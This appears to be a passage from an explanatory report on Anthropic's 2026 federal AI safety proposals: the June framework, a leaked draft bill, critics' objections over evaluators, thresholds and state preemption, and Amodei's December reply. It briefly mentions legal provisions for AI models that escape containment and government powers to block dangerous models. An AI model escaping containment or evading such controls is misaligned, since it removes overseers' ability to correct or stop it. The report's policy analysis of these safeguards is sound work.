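For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a waiting period before companies could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it this way, and it had postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. These examples show that a company can slow down a little and survive. But a law with a two-week wait would require almost nothing extra of Anthropic, so critics could reasonably ask whether two weeks is long enough to find anything.

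Amodei accepted that slower American development could help China catch up. He therefore proposed combining domestic rules with stricter controls on chips, remote access to data centres and distillation. If the controls worked, they would preserve more of the American lead, but smuggling or Chinese progress in chips would weaken the plan.

In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) presented the essay to Newsweek's readers mainly as a contribution to the coming debate in Congress. This was sensible because the prospects for its ideas had changed greatly since June. Stanton wrote that Democrats could push a bill through even if the White House responded coolly. Steven Cohen, a Columbia University professor quoted in the article, was more pessimistic: he expected the administration to veto anything Congress passed and thought a bipartisan approach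 was possible but unlikely. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes.

Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Stanton that Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate. The September talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar support her view, at least for a narrow bill. According to the summary line of Terry's National Review article, Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". That describes the White House better than Congress, where members of both parties had sponsored bills with similar provisions, though they may not have taken them from him.

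Trump might sign a narrow bill if it also overrode state AI laws, as he had asked Congress to do. The House bill and the Senate draft both suggest a bargain of that kind. But in his November essay, Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could add to, so he might have to choose between the blocking power and the state laws he had supported.

### What had become law by December

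Congress had not enacted any of the June proposal's testing duties or its blocking power. The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Stanton wrote at the end of November that American AI legislation had largely stalled.

The states had gone further on the provisions that Anthropic's framework shares with earlier laws. But even the newest state law, Illinois' SB 315, had passed the legislature before the essay appeared, and it doesn't give anyone the power to block a model.

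Federal bills will expire if Congress does not pass them before the new members take office on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and the others, but the bills would have to start over in committees led by Democrats.

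## Why did some supporters of AI regulation object?

Some supporters of AI regulation thought the rules Amodei proposed were too weak to stop a dangerous model. Others thought the rules dealt with the wrong harms, or did not want an AI company to write them. The strongest criticism came in October, after Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Searches found no detailed reply to the June essay from a safety campaign or civil liberties group, so most of this criticism concerns what Anthropic proposed afterwards.

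### What are regulatory markets?

Amodei's essay suggested "regulatory markets", an idea from people who had long wanted AI regulation, as an alternative to testing by a government agency. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, had proposed such markets for AI in a 2019 paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*.

In their scheme, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain kind of accident. It then licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve those results. Every AI company must hire one but can choose which. The government keeps checking the private regulators and can take away the licence of any that lets its clients fall short.

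Private regulators can pay for scarce experts and change their tests faster than a government department can. This partly addresses the worry, which Amodei took from Hayek, that officials know too little to regulate well. But companies might hire whichever regulator asks the least of them. The licence prevents this, because a private regulator that could lose its whole business by being lenient has a reason to be strict.

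In its June framework, Anthropic recommended government standards for evaluators but only "exploring" a licensing system. It also suggested that evaluators might have to wait before taking a job with a developer. The evaluators would have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators because evaluators would give an opinion on a company's risks, while the private regulators would set rules for it.

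Some advocates want the government to do the testing first. ARI, a pro-regulation group, sets out its conditions for a federal law in *the path for federal frontier ai governance*. Because no private market for testing exists yet, ARI wants the government to start the work and gradually hand it over to approved private organisations. Anthropic suggests nearly the opposite order, with private evaluators first and a government testing service perhaps replacing them later. ARI's order is slower to set up, but it avoids relying on private evaluators before anyone knows whether they are any good.

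### Karpf on who should set the pace

Dave Karpf responded to Amodei's September essay, rather than the June one, in Tech Policy Press on 17 September. Karpf believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. But he thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

Karpf argues that Amodei consistently asks for rules that give Anthropic an advantage, because they would require every company to do the testing Anthropic already does. He also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they hinder the company. The draft bill that leaked a month later made this prediction seem more plausible.

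Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators Amodei wanted to place inside each company. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He writes that an evaluator with the same skills, working beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the salary, would eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's investors paid the evaluators a similar salary instead, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check. Karpf compares the plan to the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

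He also cites the blogger SE Gyges on METR, the evaluation group that Amodei gave as an example. Gyges thinks METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

Congress could reduce these problems by taxing AI companies to pay the evaluators and by making evaluators wait a couple of years before joining a developer. The June framework mentions similar measures, but only as possible additions.

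In June, Amodei asked for legal duties, fines and a government power to block models, so Karpf exaggerates when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the AI industry to regulate itself. That description fits the September essay better, because one step of its plan was for companies to agree on safety standards among themselves.

### The leaked draft bill

Politico, citing three anonymous people with knowledge of the effort, reported on 16 October that Anthropic had quietly offered members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

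Like the framework, the draft required independent evaluators. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department. But the draft was weaker than the framework in several ways, and in some respects weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the July House bill.

| | June framework | Leaked draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
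| Evaluators | government standards, perhaps licences | register with Commerce and certify themselves | licensed |
| Grounds for blocking a model | significant catastrophic risk, or missing or inadequate evaluations | imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1B in damage | imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | agency or court | federal court | Commerce Secretary |
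| State laws on frontier AI | overridden only by a federal law as strong as the framework's strongest measures | overridden | overridden |

If a developer refused to let any evaluator see its new model, that refusal alone would be grounds under the framework for seeking a ban on the developer's further releases. Under the leaked draft, the government would still have to show that the model posed an imminent danger, and it would have no evaluation to use as evidence.

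Developers could also pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. A company could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year, and evaluators would know this.

### Could the government still stop a dangerous model?

Three days later, the journalist Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case in federal court, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator.

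The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge might consider that harm anyway, but a law that lists only the harms of blocking the model gives the developer's lawyers an advantage.

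The draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, a restriction that the FRONTIER Act does not contain, according to Hashim. Because of this restriction, Calvin thought the draft probably made it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law. A state could no longer act if the Commerce Department decided not to, and the department's political leaders might have many reasons not to.

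Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, criticised the rules on evaluators. He expected that, without standards or licences, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The draft kept the market from Hadfield and Clark's scheme but omitted licensing, although the scheme depends on the government being able to revoke a lenient regulator's licence.

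Hashim also linked to criticism from Alex Bores, the New York legislator whose congressional campaign had benefited from Anthropic's money.

Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It had good provisions on security at AI companies, and it dealt with models that escape containment and with automated AI research. But he thought these gains were much smaller than the losses.

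His explanation was that Anthropic wanted to protect itself after the government had treated it badly. The June export order makes this plausible. But Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft would not replace export controls. If so, Commerce could have issued the same order again, and the draft would have protected Anthropic less than its drafters or critics might have expected.

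### Anthropic's first defence

Cimino answered the critics within days. He wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see what the framework might look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with only a few of them. The text did not include everything the company wanted.

He admitted the language on state laws needed work. A revised version would make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not restrict the states. This was a fair description of the politics, but Anthropic had offered that restriction in its own draft before those members had given anything in return.

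Cimino defended the role of the courts. He compared it to their role in workplace safety and chemical hazard cases, where they can act quickly in an emergency. He also said the government should not face a burden of proof so high that it never uses the power.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this comparison alarming because a factory accident does limited damage, while an AI disaster might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take the model down first and argue in court afterwards. He noted that this had already happened to Fable 5, but that the improvised process had damaged relations with allies and a formal procedure would be much better.

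Mowshowitz added that even workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Cimino's own comparison therefore supports faster court action than many people would expect.

The June framework's option of temporary emergency orders could satisfy both sides. An order would stop a model quickly but lapse unless a judge upheld it, so an official with a weak case could not keep the model offline for long.

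By 20 October, the argument was about Anthropic's reputation as well as the bill. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as long known for promoting safety but now on the defensive. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) opened with the changes Anthropic had promised.

### Did the draft meet Anthropic's own condition?

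In June, Anthropic had said that federal law should override state laws only if it was at least as strong as the company's own framework. The leaked draft did not meet that condition. It lacked the government standards for evaluators that the framework recommended, and it made blocking a model harder.

Anthropic could reply that the framework offers several options for the blocking power, including one that works only through the courts. But that wouldn't answer the objection about missing standards, because the draft would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

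That rigidity matters more when the states can't act. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, told Hashim that a law overriding state safety rules should at least be able to evolve. Amodei had similarly warned in June that fixed lists of requirements can miss the biggest risks. Under the draft, correcting such a list would have taken another act of Congress.

Advocates had already made the same complaint about other proposals. In July, Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but said it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's June plan for specifying preemption in much more detail than the tests and testers meant to replace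 the state laws. These objections are good evidence that the critics were not simply hostile to Anthropic.

### Which harms should the law cover?

As Cimino pointed out, the draft took its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion from California law. But the state laws use it mainly to decide what companies must assess and report. Using it to decide when the government can stop a model has much larger consequences.

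Another attack like the one on Hugging Face in July would probably do too little damage to reach the threshold. Mowshowitz thought that complaints about high thresholds had always been valid, and that the July attack gave people who wanted lower ones a real example. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

Lowering the thresholds would not satisfy people who care most about other kinds of harm. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm or a hiring system that rejects older applicants would not count as a catastrophe under any of these proposals. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had argued that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause. That would not require a new law.

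A narrow bill on catastrophes could coexist with stronger consumer protection. The leaked draft, like the framework, left child safety and some other matters to the states. The objection is therefore mostly about priorities. Congress passes few technology laws, and members who had just passed one on biological weapons and rogue AI might feel they had dealt with the subject.

### Should an AI company write the bill?

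On 25 October, the technology writer Merchant (2026) objected in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* that Anthropic was trying to write its own laws in response to fears its own leaders and staff had stirred up. He called the bill "a bad joke" and rejected the other AI companies' plans too.

Companies and campaign groups often give draft bills to members of Congress, and a company that builds frontier models knows things about them that a congressional office does not. But Merchant's objection is stronger because Anthropic circulated this draft confidentially. Anyone could read the June framework and find its weak points, but outsiders saw the draft only because someone leaked it. Within three days, they had found problems that Anthropic agreed to fix.

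### Amodei's reply in December

In early December, Amodei answered a critic in a long post on X. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 dated 7 December, includes a full translation of the post but does not name the critic. According to the post, the critic worked with colleagues on AI safeguards and had written an article accusing Anthropic of inconsistency.

Amodei said he strongly disagreed. He wrote that Anthropic would support the measures in his essay from the previous week, and federal rules mainly as a minimum that states could exceed.

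Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes in the leaked text, which he had not read himself. Anthropic should not have packaged it to look like a complete bill, and its language on overriding state laws was too broad. He explained that it was a quick attempt to put the framework into legal language after some congressional offices asked for it, not a serious campaign to pass a bill. For a real campaign, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

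This makes it less likely that Amodei secretly wanted the weaker rules. But it doesn't fit well with the Anthropic spokesperson's statement to Politico in October that the bill contained sensible policies on which Congress should act. Amodei also wrote that there was no difference between what Anthropic advocates in private and what it publishes, but the text he had just called too broad was such a difference, even if nobody intended it.

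Much of the post was about SB 1047, the 2024 California bill. Amodei believed it had no chance of becoming law unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and all of them hated it. He spent weeks studying the bill, drafted alternatives and wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. Anthropic then gave the amended bill cautious support, and he called the governor. He thinks safety advocates misjudged the politics and, by pushing too strong a bill, helped create the anti-regulation coalition of the next two years.

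Amodei's account shows that he worked hard for a compromise, but it can't show that the compromise was necessary. The governor vetoed the amended bill anyway. The veto is consistent with both Amodei's view that industry opposition was decisive and the advocates' suspicion that weakening a bill doesn't always win enough support to pass it.

He also argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models often becomes careless and approves too much, because nobody makes it explain its decisions, while an agency that must justify itself to a court tends to work more rigorously. This may well be true of routine approvals. But a court can demand good reasons without ignoring the evaluators' findings or weighing only the harm of blocking a model, and Amodei did not defend those parts of the draft.

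He was not sure Anthropic would draft legislation again. He thought it might be better to offer a less formal framework that members of Congress could use in their own bills, which would partly answer the objection that a company should not write the law.
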